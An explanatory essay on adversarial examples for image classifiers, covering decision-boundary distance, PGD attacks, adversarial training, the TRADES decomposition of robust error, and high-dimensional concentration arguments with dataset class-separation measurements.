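# Adversarial vulnerability as nearness to the decision boundary, and the TRADES training method

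## Adversarial examples, decision boundaries and the distance to them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has slightly and deliberately changed so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. The standard cases are photographs. On the first page of *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) show a picture that a network labels "whale", then labels "turtle" after a faint change to the pixels, though the picture looks the same. The problem is older than deep learning, since spammers were already adding characters to their emails to get past filters. In their survey *Adversarial Examples*, Yuan, He and colleagues (2017) credit Szegedy and co-authors with the first such inputs for deep neural networks.

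One explanation for this is geometric. A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one or more for each label. If most real images lie very close to the edge of their region, a small change in the right direction moves them across it. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) makes this explanation precise and derives from it a training method, TRADES, which aims to push the edges away from the data. To judge the explanation, we need to define the edge, say what counts as "close", and find a way to measure the distance.

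### From an image to a label

Much of the evidence comes from the CIFAR-10 image collection. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, describes 60,000 colour images in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 32 pixels by 32, and each pixel has three colour values, so an image is a list of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually rescale these numbers from 0–255 to 0–1. An image can be treated as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, and altering the image moves the point.

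A classifier for these images is a function that takes in the 3,072 numbers and puts out ten, one score per class. The scores go by the name of logits, and the label is simply the class with the largest logit. To turn logits z₁, …, z₁₀ into probabilities, the network applies the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀))

With three classes and logits of 4, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 72%, 27% and 1%. Ordinary training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is −log of the probability the network assigns to the correct class.

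Softmax keeps the order of the logits, so it never changes the label, but the probabilities it produces depend on the logits' scale. Multiplying every image's logits by ten would raise the leading class in the example above from 72% to 99.995%, yet no label would change. A confident prediction is therefore poor evidence that an image lies far from the edge of its region.

### Norms and the perturbation budget

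A norm measures the size of a change δ, and two norms matter here. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest entry, ignoring sign. The two can differ greatly when δ has many entries. Changing one colour value by 0.1 gives a size of 0.1 in both norms, while changing all 3,072 values by 0.1 still gives 0.1 in ℓ∞ but about 5.5 in ℓ2.

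The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make, measured in a stated norm. The usual budgets for CIFAR-10 are ε = 8/255 (about 0.031) in ℓ∞ and ε = 0.5 in ℓ2, the values used by RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. The ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, explain that researchers choose such thresholds so that the true label should stay the same under every allowed change. They also acknowledge that resisting these small changes is necessary for robustness but not sufficient, since it leaves out rotations, colour shifts and much else.

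Given a norm and a budget ε, an adversarial example for a correctly classified image x is a valid image (all values between 0 and 1) that lies within ε of x in that norm and that the classifier labels differently.

### The decision boundary

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. With two classes, a single score f(x) is enough, positive for one class and negative for the other, and the boundary is the set where f(x) = 0. For more classes, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) defines a boundary for each pair of classes as the set where their logits are equal. This boundary affects the label only where those two logits are higher than all the others.

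The distance from an input x to the decision boundary, also called the input margin, is the size of the smallest change to x that reaches the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call this the robustness of the classifier at x. It depends on the norm used to measure the change, so the same image can be near the boundary in one norm but not in another.

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and whose distance to the boundary exceeds ε. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, treat it as a curve that starts at the natural accuracy (accuracy on unmodified images) when ε = 0 and falls as ε grows past the distances of more images. The single percentage reported in most papers is one point on that curve.

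### The distance for a linear classifier

The distance to the decision boundary has a known formula for a linear classifier but not for a deep network. The linear formula already shows most of what is strange about adversarial examples.

Let f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, one for each input value. Changing the input by δ shifts the score f(x) by w·δ. The input reaches the boundary when this shift cancels f(x), so the attacker wants the largest possible shift for a given size of δ.

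In ℓ2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the shift to ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂, and a δ that points along w (or directly against it) attains the limit. The distance is therefore

|f(x)| / ‖w‖₂

which is the ordinary perpendicular distance from a point to a plane.

In ℓ∞, every entry of δ may be as large as ε, and there is no saving in leaving any of them unused. The best choice sets each entry to +ε or −ε according to the sign of its weight, so that all the contributions add up. Lecture notes from MIT work this out: the total shift is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The distance is then

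|f(x)| / ‖w‖₁

With several classes, the same formulas give the distance to the boundary between the predicted class and each other class, using the differences in their scores and weights. The smallest of these is the distance to the decision boundary.

Suppose there are 3,072 weights of equal size, with ‖w‖₂ = 1, and a point has a score of 0.5. Its ℓ2 distance is 0.5. Each weight has size 1/√3072, or about 0.018, so ‖w‖₁ = √3072 ≈ 55.4, and the ℓ∞ distance is 0.5/55.4 ≈ 0.009. On the 0–255 scale that is 2.3 steps per colour value, well below the usual budget of 8. An attacker who used the full budget would shift the score by about 1.74, more than three times the 0.5 needed to reach the boundary.

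Random noise is far less effective at changing the classifier's decision. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to w, so a step of length 1 along it typically shifts the score by only about 0.018. The boundary in such a direction is about 0.5 × 55.4 ≈ 28 away, and in about two-thirds of random directions it is even farther. Noise of that length changes the colour values by around 0.5 on average, half the range from darkest to brightest, which would destroy most of the picture. A person who tested this classifier with noise alone would therefore conclude that it was very stable, even though an attacker could cross the boundary with a much smaller change.

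Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that in d dimensions the distance to a linear boundary along a random direction is of the order of √d times the shortest distance. If the attacker can search a random subspace of m dimensions, the factor drops to √(d/m), so a subspace with 1% of the dimensions brings the boundary within about ten times the shortest distance. The constants in their bounds are loose for a single direction and tighten as m grows. They extend the result to curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough, a condition that has to be checked for trained networks.

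### Attacking a network, and training against the attack

A deep network's score is not linear, so an attacker has to search, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). The ℓ∞ form of PGD starts at a random point within ε of the image and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which measures how the loss responds to a small change in each colour value. It then moves every value by a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, returns any value outside the allowed range to the nearest permitted one, and repeats. On a two-class linear classifier, a single step of size ε from the image would find the worst point, because the signs of the gradient are the same everywhere.

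Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD part of training. Ordinary training picks parameters θ that make the average loss small on the images as they are. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst version of each image within the budget:

minimise over θ the average of [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where L is the loss and y the correct label. In practice PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the network then takes an ordinary training step on the perturbed images. For CIFAR-10 the attack in training took seven steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on the 0–255 scale. The resulting network labelled 87.3% of unmodified test images correctly and 45.8% of those that a 20-step PGD attack had perturbed. The same architecture reached 95.2% on unmodified images after ordinary training.

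Mądry and colleagues also give a geometric reason why adversarial training is hard. The boundary has to separate whole boxes of half-width ε around the points, rather than just the points as in ordinary training, and this can require a much more complicated surface. In their experiments, small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to one class.

### What an attack can establish

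When an attack finds an adversarial example, the distance to that example is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. A failed attack does not show that the boundary is farther away, since a better search might have found an example. Robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore also an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. Computing the distance exactly is impractical for large networks, and Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Certification methods give lower bounds, but these are often much too low.

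The gap can be large. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, examined a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and co-authors. A PGD-type attack on the cross-entropy loss left the network with a robust accuracy of 79.67%. The logits were so large that the gradient rounded to zero for almost every input value, so the attack had no direction to follow. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack far more effective, even though it does not move the decision boundary. This is an example of gradient masking, in which gradient-based attacks perform poorly even though adversarial examples are nearby.

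Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that has since become the standard test. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other targets nine wrong classes in turn, raising a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search on the network's scores instead of gradients. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Robust accuracy for the network by Atzmon and co-authors fell to 40.22%. Across 49 defended networks without random components, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but one case, and the difference exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases.

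The robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack is still an upper bound on the true value. Scionis and colleagues assembled other sets of attacks that search for the smallest successful change, and these sets matched or beat AutoAttack on most of the 13 defences tested. The researchers also found that the rankings of defences depend heavily on ε. In ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places when ε changed.

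### The question

Zhang and colleagues write that models are vulnerable because data have a large probability of lying around the decision boundary. Taken strictly, this comes close to restating the problem. Apart from ties exactly on the boundary, a correctly classified image has an adversarial example within the budget if and only if it lies within that distance of the boundary. To explain the vulnerability, the account also needs a reason why boundaries run so close to the data, either why they must or why they do when they need not. The account also includes the practical claim that training can move the boundary away without losing too much natural accuracy, which could be false even if the geometry is right.

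## Robust error as ordinary error plus boundary error

Zhang and colleagues set out their argument for two classes, with labels +1 and −1. A score function f assigns the input x to the class sign(f(x)). The classifier is right about an example (x, y) when f(x) and y have the same sign, so that f(x)y > 0, and it is wrong when f(x)y ≤ 0. Three probabilities describe how it does on a random example (X, Y):

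- Natural error, R_nat, is the probability that f(X)Y ≤ 0. The classifier is wrong about the input as it stands.
- Robust error, R_rob, is the probability that some X′ within ε of X has f(X′)Y ≤ 0. An attacker with budget ε can make the classifier wrong.
- Boundary error, R_bdy, is the probability that f(X)Y > 0 but some X′ within ε of X has f(X′)f(X) ≤ 0. The classifier is right, but its score reaches zero or changes sign within the budget.

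If f is continuous, the straight line from X to such an X′ has to meet the set where f = 0, so X lies within ε of the decision boundary. The central identity is

R_rob = R_nat + R_bdy

### The proof

Take one example (x, y) and see what it adds to each error, which is either 0 or 1.

Suppose the classifier is wrong about x. The example adds 1 to the natural error. It also adds 1 to the robust error, because the attacker can leave x unchanged. It adds 0 to the boundary error, which counts only correctly classified inputs, so its robust error equals its natural error plus its boundary error (1 = 1 + 0).

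Now suppose the classifier is right about x, so the example adds nothing to the natural error. Since y is +1 or −1 and shares the sign of f(x), we can write f(x) = |f(x)|y, and therefore

f(x′)f(x) = |f(x)| · f(x′)y

The factor |f(x)| is positive, so the left side is zero or negative exactly when f(x′)y is. A change therefore reaches the boundary exactly when it causes an error. The example adds the same amount, either 0 or 1, to the robust error and the boundary error, and it adds 0 to the ordinary error. Averaging over all examples gives the identity.

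The same argument works for ten classes if "the label changes" replaces "the sign changes". Boundary error equals natural accuracy minus robust accuracy, so readers can calculate it from published results. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues has an accuracy of 87.3% on unmodified images and 45.8% under PGD, so its natural error is 12.7% and its boundary error is at least 41.5%.

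### The alternating-label example

Zhang and colleagues construct a one-dimensional problem to show that reducing one part of the error can increase the other. Let ε = 0.1. The input is a number drawn uniformly from the interval [0, 1], which is divided into ten strips of width 0.1. The strip determines the label, which is −1 in the first strip, +1 in the second, and so on in alternation.

The best ordinary classifier copies these labels, so its natural error is 0. But it has boundaries at 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9, and every input is within 0.1 of one of them, so its boundary error and robust error are both 1. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but it has no boundary, so its robust error is also 1/2. A hybrid that copies the labels up to 0.5 and answers "positive" from there on has natural and robust errors between those of the other two.

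| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the labels | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Copies up to 0.5, then always positive | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Always positive | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

No classifier can get its robust error below 1/2 on this problem. Each input x in a negative strip has a partner x + 0.1 in the positive strip to its right, and these pairs cover the whole interval. To be robustly correct at x, a classifier must predict "negative" everywhere within 0.1 of x, including at x + 0.1, where "negative" is wrong. So it can be robustly correct on at most one input in each pair. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, reduce the construction to two equally likely points with opposite labels, closer together than the attack radius.

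The same tension arises in problems less artificial than sharp, regular strips. In *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026; a different Zhang) study problems in which the probability of a positive label varies smoothly. Suppose it rises slightly above 1/2 on one stretch of length h and dips slightly below on a neighbouring stretch. A classifier can give both stretches the same label, which adds natural error of about h times the size of the rise or dip. Or it can give them different labels, which creates a boundary and leaves a share of inputs of order ε exposed to attack on either side. Every classifier incurs at least roughly the smaller of these two errors. Under attack, it is therefore better to follow a difference only when it is broad and clear enough that ignoring it would add more error than the boundary does.

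### Does the decomposition explain adversarial examples?

Zhang and colleagues think it does. They call their result "a formal justification for the existence of adversarial examples".

With the proof alone, however, their explanation that the vulnerability comes from a large boundary error only restates the problem. The identity holds for every classifier, including ones that no attacker can fool, such as the always-positive classifier, whose boundary error is 0. The proof does not show which classifiers will have a large boundary error, or why a trained network should be one of them.

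The decomposition is still useful as bookkeeping. It separates mistakes the model makes without an attacker from those that require one, so a designer can weight the two differently, as Zhang and colleagues later do. But the statement that data lie near the boundary can mean at least three things, each of which needs quite different support.

As a definition, the claim that adversarial vulnerability is nearness to the decision boundary means only that a correctly classified input is vulnerable when some input within ε of it gets a different label. The proof above is enough to establish this, and no experiment could refute it.

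On this account, ordinary training puts decision boundaries within ε of most of the images the network classifies correctly. This is an empirical claim, and testing it requires measuring distances from ordinary test images to the boundaries of real networks, across several architectures and training methods. Paiton and colleagues, for example, searched for the boundary around 100 correctly classified test images, ten from each CIFAR-10 class.

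The strongest reading is that nearness to the boundary is unavoidable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) describes arguments that, when data are distributed in certain ways, many inputs must lie near the boundary wherever a classifier puts it. Measurements on existing networks cannot establish this, because a better network might have its boundary elsewhere. Establishing it requires a proof that covers all classifiers of some broad type (not literally all, since a constant classifier has no boundary) and evidence that real images satisfy the proof's assumptions. Refuting the claim for a given dataset and perturbation budget is simpler in principle, because a single classifier with low natural error and low boundary error would be enough. Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) observe in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* that people are commonly thought to be such classifiers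 of images.

The alternating-label example supports the boldest reading for its own distribution, where every classifier has a robust error of at least 1/2. The example is one-dimensional and this bound comes from the arrangement of the labels, so it provides no evidence that high dimension has the same effect.

### What "near" means

An image counts towards boundary error if a step of size ε in at least one direction changes its predicted label, even if the image is perfectly clear and the boundary is far away in nearly every other direction. Data "around the decision boundary" therefore need not be ambiguous to a person, like a blurry photograph that could show either a cat or a dog.

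For the linear classifier with 3,072 weights, random noise had to be far larger than an attacker's change to cross the boundary. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that, for a flat boundary at a fixed distance, the probability that noise carries a point across falls exponentially with the number of dimensions, even when the noise is much larger than that distance. Pictures of real networks are consistent with this result. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of the field, reports that most slices through input space along random directions show the boundary relatively far from a typical image.

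Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with a method by Zheng and co-authors that penalises changes in the output under random Gaussian noise. The network classified 94.64% of test images correctly, but only 0.15% under a 20-step PGD attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. Its boundary error was therefore at least 94.49%, so nearly every image it classified correctly lay within the attack budget of the decision boundary, even though its training had discouraged sensitivity to random noise.

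### When the true label changes as well

In the alternating-label example, an attacker who moves an input from 0.07 to 0.12 changes its true label from −1 to +1. The label-copying classifier correctly changes its answer too, but this counts as a robust error because the answer at the new point is compared with the label of the old one.

Other definitions treat the case differently. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three common ones. Under each, an input x is vulnerable if some x′ within ε of x meets the condition in the second column below. The last two columns give the share of vulnerable inputs in the alternating-label example.

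| Definition | Condition on the classifier's answer at x′ | Copies the labels | Always positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | differs from its answer at x | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted instance | differs from the true label of x | 1 | 1/2 |
| Error region | differs from the true label of x′ | 0 | 1 |

Robust error uses the corrupted-instance definition. Under the error-region definition, the ranking of the two classifiers reverses. The label-copying classifier is perfect, and the always-positive one fails on every input, because a permitted perturbation can move any input into a negative strip. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (2022) describes the two definitions as "in some respects, contradictory".

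The corrupted-instance version is more practical because nobody has true labels for the perturbed images. The choice often makes no difference, since all three conditions are equivalent when the classifier is right about the original image and the true label stays the same for every perturbation within the budget.

Suggala and colleagues argue that the choice does matter for the supposed conflict between accuracy and robustness. They count a change as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the same label before and after it. The label-copying classifier has no adversarial examples when the true labels are the reference. More generally, they prove that if the reference is a best possible ordinary classifier, then minimising natural error plus any positive multiple of their adversarial risk again yields a best possible ordinary classifier. The trade-off is an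 "illusion" under this definition, but the definition requires knowing the reference label at every perturbed point.

A related problem arises when labels are uncertain. In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on a one-dimensional problem with 60,000 samples, using a loss based on the usual robust error. The network's predictions did not converge to the true label probabilities. The usual loss favours predicting the same probabilities throughout the neighbourhood of x, even where the true ones vary, so a model that predicts the true probabilities is not optimal. Their alternative compares the prediction at the perturbed input x′ with the true probabilities at x′. For suitable measures of distance between predictions, the two losses differ by no more than a constant that reflects how much the true probabilities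 vary within the neighbourhood. They acknowledge that nobody can compute this constant precisely for real images.

The alternating-label example proves only that low natural error and low robust error are incompatible when the true label alternates on the scale of the attacker's budget. Chowdhury and Urner remark that they deliberately mismatched the radius and the distribution in their two-point version, and the strip example depends just as much on this mismatch. If the strips keep their width of 0.1 but the budget shrinks to 0.01, the attacker can only push inputs across a boundary if they lie within 0.01 of one of the nine boundaries. The label-copying classifier's robust error then falls from 1 to 0.18, well below the always-positive classifier's, which stays at 0.5.

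In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between images of different classes and found that the usual budgets for images look more like this second case. The true label also stays the same in the best-known adversarial examples. When a network labels a picture a whale and then, after a faint change, a turtle, its boundary runs between two pictures of a whale, and the alternating-label example gives no reason for a boundary to be there.

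## Proofs that high dimension puts inputs near a boundary

The alternating labels put a boundary near every input by construction. Several theorems from 2018 give a similar result for much more natural-looking problems. If inputs are spread widely enough through a high-dimensional space, almost every input is close to an error, even if the set of errors is small and whatever its shape. Each theorem makes an assumption about how the inputs are spread, and the main doubt is whether images satisfy it.

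### Concentration of measure

In many high-dimensional spaces, if a region holds half of the inputs, then nearly all the inputs are in it or within a short distance of it. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure.

A sphere shows why high dimension puts inputs near a boundary. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n. When n is large, nearly all of the surface therefore lies in a thin band around any given equator, and a short step can move almost any point in one hemisphere to the other.

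An isoperimetric inequality identifies which region, among those of equal probability, gains the least probability when expanded by a given distance. For Gaussian inputs, that region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. So for a given error rate, a classifier has the fewest inputs within a given distance of an error when its errors form a half-space.

Suppose each input value is an independent Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs. In the best case for robustness, the errors are the inputs whose coordinate in some direction exceeds 2.33σ. Half of all inputs have a positive coordinate in that direction and so lie within 2.33σ of an error, and 99% lie within 4.65σ. These distances do not depend on the dimension n, but the length of a typical input is about σ√n, or 55σ when n is 3,072. A change of about 4% of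 that length is therefore enough to reach an error from half of the inputs.

Making the classifier more accurate adds little distance between inputs and their nearest errors. If it misclassifies one input in ten million, half of the inputs are still within 5.2σ of an error.

### The concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. The task is to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. In 500 dimensions, a network with two hidden layers trained on 50 million points made no errors on 20 million new ones. A PGD attack that stayed on the sphere still found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere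 were 1.25 apart.

Their theorem caps the average distance to the nearest error at roughly the Gaussian figure divided by √n. For n = 500 and an error rate of one in ten million, the cap is 5.2/√500, or about 0.23. They trained 60 networks of three designs, and wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the cap.

The limit applies only to classifiers that make some errors on the spheres. Checking whether a point's length exceeds 1.15 classifies every point correctly. One of the three designs, whose hidden units square their inputs, learned a perfect boundary from unlimited data. When trained on only a million points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was in the wrong place along most of the 500 axes. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another method that produces a nearly perfect robust classifier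 from a modest number of points. The geometry explains why points lie close to an error even when errors are rare, but not why the network makes errors.

### Three broader theorems

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, extend the argument to any space where measure concentrates. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than b from a region holding at least half of them. Suppose the classifier's error rate is greater than α(b). If half of the inputs were farther than b from every error, then every error would be farther than b from that half, and the error rate could be at most α(b), a contradiction. More than half of the inputs must therefore lie within b of an error, and enlarging the region they form reaches nearly all the rest. If an input consists of n independent parts, the attacker needs to change only on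 the order of √n of them.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, consider images as points in a cube, with every value between 0 and 1. Let U be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere, where 1 is the density of inputs spread evenly over the cube. If the classifier assigns the class to no more than half of the cube, their proof shows that the share of the class that is either misclassified or within ε of another label in ℓ2 is at least

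1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

With U = 1 and ε = 1, this bound is 99.3%. A distance of 1 is small when n = 3,072, since opposite corners of the cube are then 55 apart. The same formula holds for ℓ∞ but is far less useful there, because at the usual budget of 8/255 it gives a negative number even when U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets nearly attain the ℓ∞ bound, so a better proof would not improve it much.

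*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) assumes that a smooth function, called a generator, turns a list of d Gaussian numbers into an image. Any classifier of the images also divides up the Gaussian space, where most points lie near a dividing surface. Because the generator is smooth, a small step in that space makes only a small change to the image. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L and no class has more than half of the images, over 80% of images are within 2L of an image with a different label. After rescaling, a typical image has a length of about √d, so a change of 2L is relatively small when d is large. The relevant dimension is d, which may be far smaller than the number of pixels.

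| Theorem | How the inputs are spread | What the attacker must reach |
|---|---|---|
| Gilmer and colleagues | Evenly over a sphere | An input the classifier gets wrong |
| Mahloujifar and colleagues | Any distribution that concentrates | An input the classifier gets wrong |
| Shafahi and colleagues | Over a cube, with limited density | A label other than the original's true class |
| Fawzi and colleagues | Through a smooth generator from Gaussian numbers | A changed prediction |

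The choice of definition matters most for a perfect classifier. Theorems about errors do not apply to it, because it makes none. The theorem about changed predictions does apply, and it implies that the true class itself changes within a short distance of most images.

### Errors under random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, looked for the same geometry in trained image networks. They start with a linear classifier, whose boundary is flat. If Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ causes errors on 1% of the noisy copies of an image, the boundary is 2.33σ from that image. For σ = 0.1, that distance is 0.23, while a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.54 from the original.

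For each test image, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate and used PGD to search for the nearest error. They did this for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. For most images, the distance to the error was close to the linear prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, and its boundaries were farther away than predicted. In one ImageNet example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda image as "miniature poodle". The linear model predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack that could aim for any class found an error at 0.024.

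This relationship is an observation about certain networks. The isoperimetric inequality guarantees only that if 1% of the noisy copies are errors, at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error. The original image could still be far from the boundary. Ford and colleagues found an exception in the network that Mądry and colleagues adversarially trained on MNIST, a collection of small handwritten digits. The training had made the network more robust to small changes but not more accurate under noise.

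Errors under noise are hard to remove. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. In the flat model, moving the boundary to a distance of 0.5, the usual ℓ2 budget, would require an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.21. The argument makes adversarial examples less surprising given networks' errors under noise, but those errors still need an explanation.

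### Do images fit the assumptions?

Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, so errors can be far from most inputs. Gilmer and colleagues showed this on MNIST by drawing a flat boundary across the direction in which the digits vary most. The region beyond the boundary contained 1% of the images, and the average distance from an image to that region was 6.59. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3. No trained classifier makes exactly the errors in this constructed example, but it shows that a 1% error rate does not by itself force errors to be as close to the images as the network's are.

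*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the limits for MNIST and CIFAR-10 directly from the data. In most settings, the best robust networks of the time had much higher robust error than concentration required. Fawzi and colleagues found a similar gap on CIFAR-10, using a generator that made images from 100 Gaussian numbers. Their theorem guarantees that, for a quarter of the images, a change of at most 10% of a typical image's length can change the label. The measured figure was 0.02% for an ordinary network and 0.2% for an adversarially trained one, so the theorem would allow boundaries 50 times as far away as those of the adversarially trained network.

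Another problem with the theorem for the cube is that U may be enormous. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (2026), Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues enclosed each class of images in a box aligned with the class's main directions of variation. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average box had the same volume as a cube with sides of about 0.45 at 32 × 32 pixels, and 0.05 at 96 × 96 pixels. In thousands of dimensions, even sides of 0.45 give a tiny volume and therefore a huge U. The theorem then guarantees nothing until the typical change to each colour value is about 0.5, half of the full range. The exact volumes are uncertain because calculating them required about 100 altered copies of each photograph.

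*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in an exponentially small volume. This condition is not sufficient, because the classes must also be far enough apart.

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples with Small Hamming Distance*, also point out that natural images could make up a tiny share of the region that a network assigns to their class and sit near its centre. Most of the region would still be near its edge, as the theorems prove, but the images would not.

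Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, give evidence that the spheres are a poor model in another respect. On an artificial visual task with known true labels, they restricted the attack to images that the task could produce. This removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and the rest tended to be near the true class boundary. On the spheres, a similarly restricted attack still found errors near typical points.

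Human vision is another test of these proofs, since a 3,072-value picture has the same dimension for a person as for a network. If the smooth-generator theorem implied that a tiny change to the image would alter every classifier's label, it would imply the same for human labels. Fawzi and colleagues themselves conclude that if human vision withstands small changes, no smooth generator with a very high d can describe natural images. With d = 100, the limit is loose enough for people to satisfy, so there is no contradiction. This objection doesn't apply to the theorems about true error when human judgement defines the true label, because human error is then zero.

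### What happens when resolution rises

Dimension could still matter in practice even if the theorems do not apply to images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this with three sets of images (vegetable seeds, food, and the output of ten image generators). They shrank the images to several sizes, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. At each size they trained 16 models per set, some with defences, and measured the mean squared change per colour value that an attack needed to succeed on 90% of images.

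For the most robust model at each size, the required change fell about sixfold from the smallest to the largest food images, and more than twentyfold for the generated ones. On the food images, the typical change per colour value fell from about 4.5 to 1.9 steps out of 255. But the largest images have 39 times as many values, so the total ℓ2 length of the change rose from about 2.0 to 5.2. For these images, the boundary therefore moved closer when measured per value but farther away when measured by total length.

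Higher dimension does not necessarily reduce the robustness a classifier can achieve per pixel. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that this leaves the best achievable robustness per pixel unchanged, yet ordinary networks became much easier to fool. They also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072, and found the CIFAR-10 networks far more vulnerable.

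A similar argument works for photographs. A classifier for 256 × 256 images could average each 4 × 4 block of pixels and pass the resulting 64 × 64 image to a network trained on such images. Averaging cannot increase the mean squared change, so fooling this classifier would take at least as large a mean squared change as fooling the smaller network. The classifier would lose any accuracy that comes from fine detail, but it would keep the smaller network's robustness. The networks trained directly on larger images were less robust.

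## How far apart the classes are, and whether robustness must cost accuracy

The theorems about high dimension do not settle whether a decision boundary must run close to real images. Measuring the distances between images of different classes is a more direct check. If two images with different labels lie within 2ε of each other, the point halfway between them is within ε of both. A classifier gives that point only one label, so an attacker can make it wrong about at least one of the two images. If no images of different classes are that close, this obstacle to robustness does not arise.

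### The gaps in image datasets

Yang and colleagues, including TRADES's first author, Hongyang Zhang, call a set of classes r-separated when any two examples of different classes are at least 2r apart. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (images from a subset of ImageNet classes, sorted into nine groups). The table gives the smallest distances.

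| Dataset | Smallest gap, training to training | Smallest gap, test to training | Usual ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

Every gap exceeds 2ε. SVHN comes closest to the limit, with 0.094 against 0.062, while the CIFAR-10 gap is nearly seven times ε.

These figures hold only with a few images removed. The SVHN figure excludes three of the 73,257 training images, including a picture that appears twice, once labeled 1 and once labeled 5. From Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues removed three pictures that appear under both the cat and dog labels, and two very noisy images.

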